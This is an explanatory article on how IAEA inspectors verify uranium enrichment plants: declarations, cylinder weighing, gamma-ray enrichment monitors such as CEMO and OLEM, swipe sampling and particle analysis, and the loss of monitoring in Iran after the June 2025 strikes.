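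Larger plants need more measurements. For a 50% chance of detection, Boyer and colleagues calculated that a plant of 3,000 tonnes of SWU would need 429 measurements a year, including 119 laboratory analyses. A 9,000-tonne plant would need 1,284, including 356 laboratory analyses, and they considered the time and effort for so many samples prohibitive. For a 20% chance, the 9,000-tonne plant would need 457 measurements a year. They thought this lower chance appropriate where a state has an additional protocol and the IAEA can look for hidden plants by other means.

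### Declarations that the operator cannot take back

Random selection works only if the operator commits to its figures before it knows which cylinders the inspector will choose. Otherwise it could correct a cylinder's false record, or ship the cylinder away, before the inspector reached it.

The IAEA uses a "mailbox" in which the operator records each change, such as filling or disconnecting a cylinder, as soon as possible and typically within a day. The operator cannot retrieve or alter the entry afterwards, and must then keep the cylinder in an agreed place for an agreed time. Inspectors may arrive at short notice on a randomly chosen day to compare the entries with what is at the plant.

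This method began in factories that make reactor fuel, where inspectors worried that operators might lend each other uranium so that inspectors would count it twice. In enrichment plants, it also helps inspectors detect undeclared feed. According to Boyer and colleagues, the approach agreed in 1983 did not explicitly deal with undeclared feed, and the IAEA later adopted mailboxes and random inspections to fill this gap. If an inspector finds a cylinder attached to the process without a matching entry, the operator can no longer change the records to hide the discrepancy.

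The IAEA's design guide recommends that every receipt and shipment be available for inspectors to select, and that they verify at least 20% of the flow. Holding cylinders for possible selection delays the operator's deliveries. The example plant fills about one product cylinder a day, so holding each one for a week would keep about seven finished cylinders back from customers at any time.

### Weighing cylinders continuously

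Feed and withdrawal stations often contain load cells, sensors that weigh a cylinder while it is attached to the process. *Load cell monitoring in Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Carchon, Dechamp and colleagues, 2010) proposes recording these weights continuously and checking whether they fit normal operation. Feed cylinders should lose weight at the same overall rate as product and tails cylinders gain it, apart from small changes in the amount of gas inside the plant. The recording would also show when each cylinder was attached, and inspectors could compare those times with the entries in the mailbox.

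Goldston and colleagues expect that load cells combined with enrichment monitors on the pipes could close both uranium balances for each section of a plant in near real time. Inspectors could then visit when the readings gave them a reason to, and might be able to release product cylinders remotely. But the load cells belong to the operator, so their readings are not fully independent. Boyer and colleagues suggest comparing these readings with the weights from the accounting scales. Inspectors would still have to confirm that both weights came from the same cylinder.

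Equipment can also fail. In Boyer and colleagues' 3,000-tonne plant, about 14 feed cylinders would pass unverified after one failure if the system sent data to the IAEA weekly, and 58 if it sent data monthly.

Operators worry more about how much a continuous record discloses. One proposal is to send the IAEA only a coloured status light each day. Green would mean all is well, and yellow, orange or red would mean increasingly serious gaps in the data. The IAEA would then learn little about daily operations, but Boyer and colleagues point out that inspectors would have no data to confirm that the system had carried out its checks.

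### What inspectors learn from the accounts

Even the ordinary accounts reveal a good deal about the operator's business. Inspectors learn how much uranium the plant handles, when cylinders arrive and leave, and the enrichment of the product and tails. From these they can calculate the total separative work. The tails enrichment would probably interest a competitor, because it shows how the operator trades off uranium use against separative work.

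The accounts don't cover the rotor's design, materials or speed, or how the centrifuges are connected. They also leave out the number of machines, which inspectors would need to work out each machine's output. Continuous weighing reveals more, because inspectors could see how each section performs and how often it stops.

### Iran's uranium since June 2025

All these methods assume that inspectors can reach the uranium. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, and Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it was enriched to 60%, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

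Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By mid-November 2026, they had been unable to do so for seventeen months. No one outside Iran can therefore check any later changes to the opening stock of 440.9 kilograms. ThePrint reported in early 2026 that the IAEA and Western governments believe most of the material survived. Diplomats have said that much of it was stored in tunnels at Isfahan.

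In June 2026 the IAEA reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" over all the declared material at the affected sites, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. Inspectors could not easily restore it by going back and weighing what they found. If they found 400 kilograms, the missing 41 kilograms would contain about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity of HEU. Inspectors could not tell from the accounts alone whether the bombs had scattered the missing material or somebody had taken it.

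The IAEA has no starting point for its uranium accounts at another Iranian plant. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, the day the bombing began. In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also called the lack of information about Iran's sites and material "a matter of proliferation concern" and said inspectors were ready to return at short notice. At an IAEA board meeting six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

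Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions permit, but that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It has also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. Screens and special balance areas let inspectors check uranium without seeing the centrifuges, but they do not meet this concern, because inspectors still have to know where the uranium is, and a state that expects to be bombed may want to keep its location secret.

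## Measuring enrichment in pipes and cylinders

Inspectors need to measure enrichment to close the uranium-235 balance and to catch an operator making HEU. They can often do this without opening the pipe or cylinder, because uranium-235 emits gamma rays that pass through metal.

### Counting gamma rays through a pipe wall

Uranium-235 emits a gamma ray of about 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV) in about 57% of its decays, while uranium-238 emits none at that energy. A detector clamped to the outside of a pipe sorts the gamma rays by energy and counts those near 186 keV.

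The count depends on how much uranium-235 is in front of the detector, which is not the same as the enrichment. If the pressure in the pipe doubles, the count from the gas doubles too, even though the enrichment has not changed. Inspectors therefore calculate the density of the gas from its pressure and temperature. They also subtract gamma rays from other sources, mainly solid uranium deposits on the inside of the pipe. March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues (2016), in *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, give the relation:

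ε = K · (R − B) / ρ

Here ε is the enrichment in percent, R is the number of counts per second, B is the background from deposits and surroundings, and ρ is the density of the UF6 in kilograms per cubic metre. Inspectors find the constant K by calibrating the detector on a pipe of the same kind.

In one of the Oak Ridge tests, a steel pipe held gas enriched to 4.62% at a pressure of 45.6 Torr, about 6% of atmospheric pressure. At 20 °C, the gas's density would be about 0.88 kilograms per cubic metre. The detector counted about 39.4 gamma rays per second, of which about 20 were background. With K at 0.211, the calculated enrichment is 0.211 × 19.4 / 0.88, or about 4.65%.

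This close match proves little, because the team had calculated K from the same gas. The other gases are a better test. With the same K, the calculated enrichment is about 2.9% for the 2.97% gas, but only 5.5% for the 6.0% gas. March-Leuba and colleagues considered K consistent across the whole range, but the uncertainty of about 1 Torr in their pressure readings is too small to explain the shortfall in the 6.0% gas at 57 Torr. An error of this size would matter in a uranium balance, but not to an inspector looking for weapons material, because the 93.7% gas, at a third of the pressure, gave almost seven times as many counts as the 4.62% gas.

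### Separating the gas from the deposits

The gamma rays from a deposit have the same energies as those from the gas, so the detector cannot tell them apart by energy. Inspectors can separate them by waiting for the gas pressure to change. When it rises, the gas emits more gamma rays, but the deposit emits the same number as before. A plot of the count rate against the density of the gas is a straight line. Its height at zero density is the background, and its slope is proportional to the enrichment.

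These pressure changes occur during normal plant operation. Lombardi (2012) reports in *From the Lab to the Real World*, a thesis on errors in enrichment monitoring, that the pressure in the pipe drops sharply when workers attach a chilled, empty cylinder for filling. March-Leuba and colleagues tested the calculation on 100 hours of simulated readings from gas enriched to 5%, in which the background either jumped or drifted up and down. The calculated enrichment averaged between 4.98% and 5.01%.

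If the pressure hardly changes, inspectors have to find the background another way. They can assume that the declared enrichment is correct, calculate how many counts the gas should produce, and treat the rest as background. But if the operator is running 5% gas and declares 4.5%, they will attribute the extra counts to deposits, and later readings will wrongly agree with the declaration. Inspectors could avoid this by sending a gas sample to a laboratory when they calibrate the monitor.

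### From a portable detector to a permanent one

Inspectors at Capenhurst used a portable instrument, the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor (CHEM), on the cascade pipework to confirm that the gas was LEU. They needed only a yes-or-no answer from it, not an exact percentage. *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants*, by Baker, Dekker and colleagues, explains its use from the operator's point of view. After about nine years of inspections that included such checks, Baker and colleagues wrote that inspectors had been able to confirm that Urenco's plants made only LEU.

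These intermittent measurements were slow. The detectors often needed liquid nitrogen cooling, and some early pipes were narrow and had thick deposits, so the gas contributed little to the signal. The operator's staff had to supervise throughout. After the inspector left, nobody measured the enrichment until the next visit.

The Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO), which Britain developed for the IAEA, stayed mounted on the pipe. At Capenhurst it was on the product pipe of each cascade, just outside the cascade hall, where inspectors could reach it without using up an unannounced visit. It measured the gas pressure by sending 22 keV X-rays through the pipe from a small source of radioactive cadmium-109. The more gas there was, the fewer X-rays reached the detector.

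CEMO also gave a yes-or-no answer. It calculated the enrichment, added three standard deviations, and confirmed LEU production if the result was below a set limit. A version with eight detectors began monitoring eight Capenhurst cascades in July 1992. Baker and colleagues called its accuracy "extremely high" and expected no false alarms in normal operation. In a short trial at Almelo, on pipes carrying product at about 4% and tails at about 0.3%, the readings varied about as much as expected from chance. Lombardi describes CEMO more cautiously, as able only to distinguish uranium at about 4% from uranium above 20%. Inspectors could not have relied on an instrument with that limit to detect uranium at 10%, even though most of the work of reaching weapons grade is complete by then.

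CEMO's weaknesses came mainly from the X-ray measurement. On one newly started cascade at Capenhurst, the deposit contributed more than twice as much to the signal as the gas did, and inspectors had to adjust the calibration. The cadmium source lost half its strength every 463 days and typically needed replacing every two to four years. The pipe wall also absorbed far more X-rays than the gas did. Lombardi notes that a 4-millimetre wall can vary by 0.4 millimetres either way, so a calibration on one pipe could be wrong for another.

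Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to solve some of these problems with an X-ray tube, which lasts for decades and can be switched off by staff. It tested two versions of its Advanced Enrichment Monitor at Capenhurst, one with the tube and one with a pressure reading instead. Lombardi reports that the version without the tube stayed well within 1% of the correct enrichment for almost two months. *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP*, a presentation by Los Alamos and Urenco, also reports an error normally below 1%, but mentions some jumps in the readings.

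### The On-Line Enrichment Monitor

The IAEA first installed the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) at Natanz in Iran in 2016. It needs no radioactive source and calculates the gas density from pressure and temperature. Inspectors can put it on the pipes that carry feed, product or tails, according to *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016).

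OLEM is installed outside the cascade hall on a unit header, a pipe that carries gas from several cascades. A pump has already raised the gas pressure there from a few Torr to about 40 Torr, so the detector has more gas in front of it and deposits make up a smaller share of the signal. Using the shared pipe also reduces the number of instruments needed. Goldston and colleagues' example plant has eight units of ten cascades each. It would need 24 OLEMs to cover the feed, product and tails of every unit, but 80 CEMOs to cover only the product of every cascade.

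OLEM reports enrichment as a percentage over time, typically taking a new gamma-ray measurement every ten minutes. A small computer inside it analyses the data and sends the results over an encrypted network. OLEM measures the concentration of uranium-235 in the gas in front of the detector, so it would give the same reading whether the gas was moving quickly or slowly. Inspectors therefore need load cells or a flow meter to find out how much uranium has passed. NNSA's *OLEM* (2016), a short account from the US agency that funded the work, incorrectly describes the device as counting the uranium-235 atoms that pass through the pipe in a fixed time.

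Goldston and colleagues put OLEM's accuracy at a few percent, which is enough to detect HEU but much too coarse to close the material balance of a large plant. OLEM also cannot measure gas that the operator removes upstream of the monitor. Baker and colleagues had raised the same concern about putting CEMO on a shared pipe, and recommended seals or cameras at any upstream point where someone could remove gas.

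Deposits remain the main source of uncertainty. Analysts can estimate their effect and subtract it from OLEM's data, but according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026), this takes extra time and expertise and makes the results less certain.

The laboratory's prototype replacement, the UF6 Gas Enrichment Sensor (UGES), would attach to the same kind of pipe. It has an array of small detectors behind two kinds of collimator, a shield with an opening that limits the directions from which gamma rays can arrive. The gas fills the pipe and the deposits line its wall, so the two openings admit different proportions of gamma rays from each. If G is the signal from the gas and D the signal from the deposits, the detectors record:

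R₁ = a₁G + b₁D

R₂ = a₂G + b₂D

The four constants come from the shape of the openings and the pipe, so the computer can solve for G and D without waiting for the pressure to change. UGES weighs less than 30 pounds (14 kilograms), about half as much as OLEM.

By January 2026 the laboratory had built UGES and tested it in-house, and its team had visited the IAEA's centre at Capenhurst. Testing was to continue there over the following months as deposits built up in the pipes. The laboratory expects UGES to be more accurate than OLEM but gives no figure. Even if UGES perfectly distinguishes the deposits from the gas, inspectors will still need the gas's density to calculate its enrichment.

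### Hand-held readings, laboratory samples and unattended monitors

A full cylinder is simpler to measure in one respect, because the count rate depends on the enrichment of the UF6 and not on how much of it the cylinder holds. The UF6 is solid and so dense that 186 keV gamma rays from deep inside cannot escape. The detector counts only those from the outermost centimetre or so, and the thickness of this layer hardly varies. The inspector still has to correct for the thickness of the steel, and uranium of a different enrichment in the middle of the cylinder would not affect the reading.

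Inspectors can also have a laboratory analyse a sample, or leave a monitor running on a pipe. Each method has different costs for the inspectorate and the operator:

| Method | Accuracy for enriched product | Delay | Main cost | What the operator must allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-held gamma reading | About 4% | Minutes | An inspector's time at each cylinder | Access to the cylinders |
| Laboratory analysis of a sample | About 0.1% | Up to three weeks | Sampling, transport and skilled chemistry | Someone opening a cylinder or pipe and removing uranium |
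| Unattended monitor on a pipe | A few percent | Minutes to hours | Equipment, calibration and upkeep | A permanent instrument and, usually, a pressure signal |

The three-week figure comes from NNSA. Inspectors can shorten the delay by analysing samples at the plant, but the chemistry is laborious. Spectroscopy (2026) describes an attempt to measure UF6 gas directly with a laser, which would need much less preparation.

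None of these methods can replace the others. Only laboratory analysis is accurate enough for a tight uranium balance, but its results take three weeks, which is most of the month in which inspectors are supposed to detect HEU production. A hand-held reading is quick, but someone has to be there to take it. A monitor runs continuously but measures only the gas in its own pipe.

Researchers have also tried to automate the cylinder readings. Mace, Orton and colleagues (2011) describe a system intended to check more cylinders than inspectors with hand-held instruments could, more accurately and at lower cost. An automatic station like this can count neutrons as well as gamma rays. The neutrons come mainly from uranium-234, a rare isotope that emits alpha particles, which knock neutrons out of the fluorine in UF6. Neutrons pass through the solid much more easily than gamma rays do, so the station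 can also measure the middle of the cylinder. The neutron count measures uranium-235 only indirectly. Enrichment raises the share of both isotopes, but the ratio between them depends partly on where the uranium came from.

### Detecting HEU production within hours

Goldston and colleagues argue for unattended monitors largely because a big plant could produce weapons material so quickly. They consider an operator who rearranges one of the eight units to make HEU while the other seven continue to make 5% uranium. If the operator also used ten days' stored output, the plant could produce 17 significant quantities a month, or one about every 42 hours. Inspectors could meet the IAEA's deadline by discovering this after a month, but that would be far too late.

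A smaller plant, with a capacity of 500 tonnes of SWU a year and a month's production in store, could make about 1.7 significant quantities in three days. The operator would first have to change the pipes, which Goldston and colleagues think might take only days.

They suggest that each monitor send a very short message about every six hours to indicate whether the instrument is working and whether the plant is operating normally or an inspector needs to check. If inspectors stationed nearby then entered the hall on two hours' notice, they might arrive about eight hours after production started. By then, the rearranged unit would have made about a fifth of a significant quantity.

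This is a best case. In this scenario, the highly enriched uranium might never pass through the monitored pipes, and the warning would come from an interruption in the normal flow. The operator could say that the unit was down for maintenance. If such interruptions were frequent, inspectors could not visit after every one, and the delay would again depend on when they decided to go.

False alarms are a problem too. If 24 monitors each sent four messages a day, the IAEA would receive about 35,000 a year. Even if only one in 10,000 were wrong, there would be three or four false alarms a year, and each could lead to an urgent inspection. Goldston and colleagues therefore insist on extremely low false-alarm rates.

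### What enrichment readings reveal

A monitor on a single cascade would reveal a good deal about how the operator runs it. The pressure depends on the centrifuges' operating conditions, which operators generally keep secret. The readings would also show how often the cascade stops and for how long, so a competitor could judge its reliability. A cascade takes hours to settle at a new enrichment after its settings change, and a specialist might be able to use that time to estimate how much gas the machines contain.

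*New generation enrichment monitoring technology for gas centrifuge enrichment plants* (2008), a Los Alamos paper, reports that CEMO's functions and accuracy suffered because plants treated the gas density and pressure as confidential. The instrument had to measure both to work.

Readings on a shared header combine the output of many cascades. The pressure beyond the pump depends largely on the pump and on how many cylinders workers are filling, so it reveals less about the centrifuges. March-Leuba and colleagues say that operators object less to pressure measurements there. Measuring there also gives the inspector a stronger signal, which is unusual for a position that protects the operator's secrets.

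Flow data are more sensitive. Liu, Lv and Ying (2016) explain in *Continuous measuring the enrichment of the tails in GCEPs* that if a plant uses natural feed, its separative capacity can be calculated from the product flow and the enrichments of the product and tails. Anyone who also knew the number of centrifuges could then work out the output per machine. OLEM supplies only the enrichments, but load cells supply the flow, so an operator has to consider what the two disclose together.

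### Relying on the operator's pressure gauge

The density in the enrichment formula usually comes from an instrument the operator controls. *Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass Flow in Enrichment Plants*, a paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, says that OLEM's design assumes a pressure signal shared with the operator, and that the IAEA would like an independent one.

If the gauge reads 10% too high, the calculated density will be 10% too high, and gas at 5.5% will appear to be at 5%. Watching the pressure rise and fall will not expose the error, because every reading is wrong by the same proportion. To disguise 60% uranium as 5%, the operator would have to make the gauge read twelve times the true pressure, which inspectors would probably notice. Small errors matter more in a uranium balance. Goldston and colleagues' plant makes about 45 tonnes of 5% uranium a month, or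 about 27 tonnes of uranium-235 a year, so a pressure error of 0.3% could hide a significant quantity.

The IAEA could put its own pressure sensor in the pipe, but operators are reluctant to let anyone cut into their pipes. *Centrifuge Sentries* (Tyler, 2020) describes work at Los Alamos on measuring the pressure from outside. A pipe expands very slightly as the pressure inside it rises, and an optical fibre on its surface can detect a stretch about the width of ten iron atoms. By 2020 this method could measure the pressure to within about 5%, and the team was aiming for 1% or better. An accuracy of 5% would be enough to expose a grossly false gauge, but it would not help much with the uranium balance.

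### The Natanz monitor after 2022

The IAEA installed OLEM at Natanz under the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on enrichment and extra monitoring. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out these commitments. It let the monitor keep running, but the data went into sealed storage in Iran, so inspectors did not get the results that OLEM was designed to give them within minutes. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) explains that the agency hoped to recover the record if Iran returned to the deal.

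On 8 June 2022 Iran told the agency to remove the monitor, along with 27 cameras and a flow meter at a heavy-water plant. Inspectors removed the equipment over the next few days and stored it at each site under IAEA seals. The agency warned that after a gap of three to four weeks at most, it would need much stricter measures to check Iran's declarations. A year later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) still listed the monitor as in storage.

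OLEM would not have measured Iran's most highly enriched uranium in any case, because the monitor was at the main Natanz plant, which was enriching to no more than 5%. Iran produced its 60% uranium at the Natanz pilot plant and at Fordow, where the IAEA installed different enrichment monitors in 2023. Grossi said they would help inspectors "detect more rapidly any variations in enrichment levels", as The National (2023) reported. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2023), they were not part of the 2015 deal.

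The attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged these plants. Inspectors have not returned, so they do not know whether the OLEM they left in storage at Natanz or the data under seal survived.

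## Taking swipe samples and reading the particles

An enrichment monitor measures the gas in one pipe, and only while the monitor is running. Inspectors also wipe dust from a plant's surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory to find out whether the plant has ever handled uranium at another enrichment level. This swipe sampling can reveal the production of highly enriched uranium (HEU) after it has stopped, and inspectors can do it without studying the centrifuges.

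### Why enrichment leaves a record in the dust

The gas in an enrichment plant is below atmospheric pressure, so a small crack usually lets air in instead of letting UF6 out. But some gas escapes when workers disconnect a cylinder or a part fails. Boyer, Anheier and colleagues (2013), in *Incorporation of New, Automated Environmental Sampling Systems into Safeguards Approaches*, cite an estimate of about 0.1 kilograms of UF6 a year for a large plant. The escaped gas reacts quickly with water vapour in the air:

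UF6 + 2 H2O → UO2F2 + 4 HF

The hydrogen fluoride (HF) is a gas and drifts away. The uranyl fluoride (UO2F2) forms solid particles about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across or smaller. A one-micrometre particle holds about four trillionths of a gram of uranium, so 0.1 kilograms of UF6 is enough to form more than ten trillion of them.

The reaction changes which atoms the uranium is bound to but not its mixture of isotopes. A particle from gas at 4% is therefore still at 4% decades later. It also comes from one small puff of gas, so it shows the enrichment at one place and moment, not the plant's average. If an operator has declared a maximum of 5% and an inspector finds a particle at 60%, either the plant has contained gas at 60% or the particle came from somewhere else. Determining which is true can take much longer than finding the particle.

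### From a bombed site in Iraq to routine inspections

The method dates from inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Bombing had wrecked a nuclear facility there, and inspectors could not carry out their usual checks. *Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016) reports that they instead wiped items from the ruins with cotton cloths, and that the dust contained uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched.

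In the mid-1990s, the IAEA adopted the collection of such traces, which it calls environmental sampling. It first used the method at enrichment plants and in hot cells, the shielded chambers where workers handle highly radioactive material.

The IAEA and Urenco also ran a trial at Capenhurst, in cascade halls that opened in 1997. Inspectors took their first swipes when the halls contained only natural uranium, and took more as the plant made its first product, at 3.4%, and then reached its maximum of 5.1%. Boyer and colleagues report that the particles matched the enrichment at each step and that the IAEA could explain the few that did not. The trial showed that the enrichment of the dust follows that of the gas, but it could not measure how often inspectors would detect secret HEU production, because none took place.

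Peter Friend of Urenco nevertheless said in 2008 that if the company were making HEU, there would be "a very high chance" of discovering it from environmental samples. Boyer and colleagues, citing a later conversation with Friend, write that Urenco trusted swipes more than CEMO, the monitor on its cascade pipes, because CEMO had given a few false alarms.

### Choosing where to wipe

On their first visits, inspectors take many samples to establish what the plant's dust normally contains, which the IAEA's glossary calls the baseline environmental signature. They can take fewer samples later because they only need to look for changes. IAEA guidance suggests one to three swipes a month at a large centrifuge plant.

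The best places to swipe are where gas is most likely to have escaped, such as cylinder connections, flanges and the surfaces around chemical traps, which catch UF6 before it reaches the exhaust. Inspectors also wipe the carts that workers push from cascade to cascade, and the tools and benches in maintenance workshops. Inside the cascade hall, they can take samples along the agreed route during any unannounced visit.

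An inspector can use a set of cloths at one spot or wipe several spots with the same cloth. Wiping several spots gives a better chance of finding something unusual with a single analysis. But if the laboratory does find something, inspectors won't know which spot it came from and will have to go back.

### Collecting the sample

Staff at the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, assemble about 1,000 sampling kits a year in a clean room with filtered air, which they enter through air showers. Each kit for ordinary surfaces contains cotton cloths, gloves, plastic bags, labels and a roll of aluminium foil. Inspectors must not use a kit if the seal on the outer bag is broken or the bag's expiry date has passed.

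Before they enter the plant, the inspectors take swipe samples of their own hands and clothing. Boyer and colleagues give the example of an inspector who spent the previous day at a research reactor checking fuel enriched to 80 or 90%. A few particles on a sleeve could end up on a swipe from an LEU plant and start an investigation. If the swipe of the inspector's clothes contains matching particles, the IAEA has an innocent explanation.

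Two inspectors, both wearing gloves, then spread the foil on a flat surface. One of them, the assistant, takes a clean cloth from the kit and hands it to the other, the collector, who wipes the surface being sampled. The assistant holds open a small bag, the collector drops the cloth in, and the assistant closes it without touching the cloth or the collector's gloves. The small bag goes into a larger one, which stays sealed until it reaches the analytical laboratory.

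They repeat this until they have at least four cloths, plus a matching set if the national authorities want their own. A state that doubts the IAEA's result can have its own cloths analysed. The assistant packs everything back into the kit's original bag, and the team checks it for radioactivity and sends it to Austria. The procedure takes 15 to 30 minutes.

### Analysts who do not know where the dust came from

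At Seibersdorf, staff replace the sample's details with a code that conceals the country and the plant. They measure the sample's gamma rays for an hour to find out how radioactive it is. They then scan it with X-rays for four or five hours to find out how much uranium is on the cloth and where. Both measurements work through the plastic, so the bag stays closed.

The laboratory then sends cloths from the same sample to partner laboratories for detailed analysis. The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*, an account of a 2021 event, gives figures of 24 partner laboratories in 11 countries and more than 400 samples a year. The network has included laboratories in Brazil, Russia and the United States, so analysts may well handle dust from a rival country's plant. The code makes it harder for them to pass on what they learn, or to let their opinion of a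 country affect how they interpret an ambiguous particle.

The IAEA also includes control samples whose composition it already knows. These look like any other sample, so a laboratory cannot take special care over them. The code may not always hide where a sample came from. Few plants in the world enrich uranium to 60%, so an analyst who finds a particle at that level could probably guess its source.

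### Measuring the whole cloth

The laboratories use two kinds of analysis, often at the same time on different cloths. In bulk analysis, chemists burn the cloth at 600 °C for four hours, dissolve the ash in acid and separate out the uranium and plutonium. A mass spectrometer then gives the atoms an electric charge, separates them by mass and counts the atoms of each isotope. It can separate them with a magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply than those of heavier ones.

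To find the total amount of uranium, the chemists add a known quantity of uranium-233, an isotope that barely occurs in nature. Suppose they add one nanogram, a billionth of a gram, and the spectrometer counts 50 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-233. The cloth must have held about 51 nanograms of uranium-238. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), such measurements are accurate to within 5–10% for the amount and 1–5% for the isotopes. The most sensitive instruments can detect around a thousandth of a trillionth of a gram.

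Despite this sensitivity, bulk analysis can miss what inspectors are looking for, because it averages everything on the cloth. If a cloth holds 1,000 particles enriched to 4% and one of the same size enriched to 60%, the average is 4.06%. The extra 0.06 percentage points are within the ordinary error of the measurement.

### Measuring one particle

Particle analysis avoids the averaging by measuring particles individually. In the older method, analysts spread the particles on a plastic film and put it in a reactor, where neutrons split some of the uranium-235 atoms. The fragments leave tracks in the film, and analysts etch the film to make the tracks visible under a microscope. A small particle with many tracks is probably rich in uranium-235. An analyst picks up such a particle, mounts it on a metal filament and heats it to at least 1,500 °C inside a mass spectrometer. For particles of one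 to five micrometres, this method measures the main isotopes to better than 1%.

The other main method, secondary ion mass spectrometry, needs no reactor. The instrument fires a beam of oxygen ions at the particles, which knocks charged atoms out of them. It makes one image from the atoms of mass 235 and another from those of mass 238, and the ratio of the two gives the enrichment of every particle in view. Analysts can survey several thousand particles in a session, then aim the beam at any that look unusual.

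There are plenty of atoms to count, even in a single particle. The IAEA has calculated the contents of a uranium oxide particle one micrometre across:

| Isotope | Natural uranium (million atoms) | LEU at 4% (million atoms) | HEU at 93% (million atoms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-238 | 9,900 | 9,600 | 600 |
| Uranium-235 | 72 | 400 | 9,300 |
| Uranium-234 | 0.55 | 3.6 | 100 |

The ion-beam instrument detects about one atom in a thousand, and practical losses can reduce this by another factor of ten. The natural particle would then give about 7,200 counts of uranium-235. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, here 85, or 1.2%. The IAEA puts the total uncertainty for a pure particle of this size at 1 to 5%. Even with a 5% uncertainty, a particle enriched to 60% would measure between 57% and 63%, far above the enrichment of reactor fuel.

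Smaller particles are harder to measure. A particle half a micrometre across has an eighth as many atoms as one a full micrometre across, and many particles also contain material other than uranium. Rare isotopes are also hard to count because a molecule can have nearly the same mass as the atom being counted. For example, an atom of uranium-235 with a hydrogen atom attached is easy to confuse with uranium-236. To separate such masses better, the IAEA uses a larger version of the ion-beam instrument.

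### What the isotopes suggest about the uranium's history

Inspectors can use the rarer isotopes to work out what an operator fed into the plant. Uranium-236 forms in reactors, so a particle with a noticeable amount of it probably contains uranium recovered from used fuel. If the operator has declared only natural feed, inspectors will ask where that uranium came from.

Uranium-234 is a subtler clue. It is lighter than uranium-235, so centrifuges concentrate it even more strongly. In the IAEA's figures, natural uranium has about 131 atoms of uranium-235 for each atom of uranium-234, and HEU has 93. The tails lose uranium-234 faster than uranium-235, so product made from tails contains less uranium-234 than product made from natural feed. Boyer and colleagues suggest that such anomalies could reveal undeclared feed, which the uranium balance can miss. But the uranium-234 content of natural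 uranium varies somewhat, and ordinary dust already contains a mixture of feed, product and tails, so this clue is seldom decisive by itself.

A particle does not show how much uranium the plant enriched. Gas from a brief test leaves the same kind of particle as gas from a year's production. A particle enriched to 60% also does not show whether the operator reached that level deliberately or by accident.

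Inspectors can in principle date a particle by its thorium-230, which forms as uranium-234 slowly decays. The amount indicates how long ago the uranium was last purified. The IAEA lists age among the things that particle analysis can indicate, but small particles are hard to date because they contain so little thorium. After ten years, the HEU particle in the table would contain about 2,820 atoms of thorium-230, and an instrument that detected one in a thousand would count about three. The 4% particle would contain only about 100 atoms, too few to expect even one count. Inspectors can narrow down the date more easily by comparing new swipes with earlier ones from the same place.

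The particles also can't show where the uranium is now. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at three places in Iran that the country had never declared as nuclear sites. The IAEA's Board demanded that Iran explain the particles and say where the material or the contaminated equipment was (IAEA, 2024). The IAEA (2025) still listed the material's location as unknown.

### What the dust could reveal about the machines

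A cloth picks up whatever is on the surface, including dust unrelated to uranium. Analysts can use an electron microscope to see a particle's shape and identify the chemical elements it contains. Dust from a cascade hall might include metal worn from the equipment, and a specialist could learn something from its composition about the alloys or coatings that the operator keeps secret.

The operator's main protection is knowing in advance where inspectors may take samples. The Shaanxi plant in China, which uses Russian centrifuges, has an unusual built-in holder where the IAEA collects particles on a paper disc called the Koshelev filter. This gives inspectors a known sampling point, but they learn less about other surfaces than they would by wiping them.

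The choice of measurement also limits what the laboratory learns. A mass spectrometer set to count uranium isotopes does not record aluminium or iron, and in bulk analysis chemists remove nearly everything except uranium and plutonium before they measure. An operator could ask for an agreement limiting laboratories to these measurements. But a particle's shape and its other elements help analysts work out which process created it, so the restriction could leave the IAEA unable to clear an honest operator of suspicion.

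### False leads and slow results

Contamination is the most common worry. At one centrifuge plant, inspectors found enriched particles that did not match the declaration. They eventually traced them to a neighboring enrichment plant, already closed, that had used a different process, gaseous diffusion. The laboratory had measured the particles correctly, but they had not come from the centrifuges.

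For this reason, when the IAEA finds a single particle, it asks questions and takes more samples before drawing a conclusion. If particles of the same enrichment turn up on several cloths and are most common near one cylinder connection, a leak there becomes a better explanation than a dirty sleeve.

Results also take time. Boyer and colleagues write that the partner laboratories can finish within two weeks of receiving a sample, but that a queue can stretch this to more than a month. With shipping, the IAEA should expect to wait at least a month, so swipes alone cannot routinely meet its goal of detecting HEU production within a month. Cost also limits how often inspectors take samples. In 2013 an IAEA official put it at around $1,000 per swipe, including labour and laboratory time.

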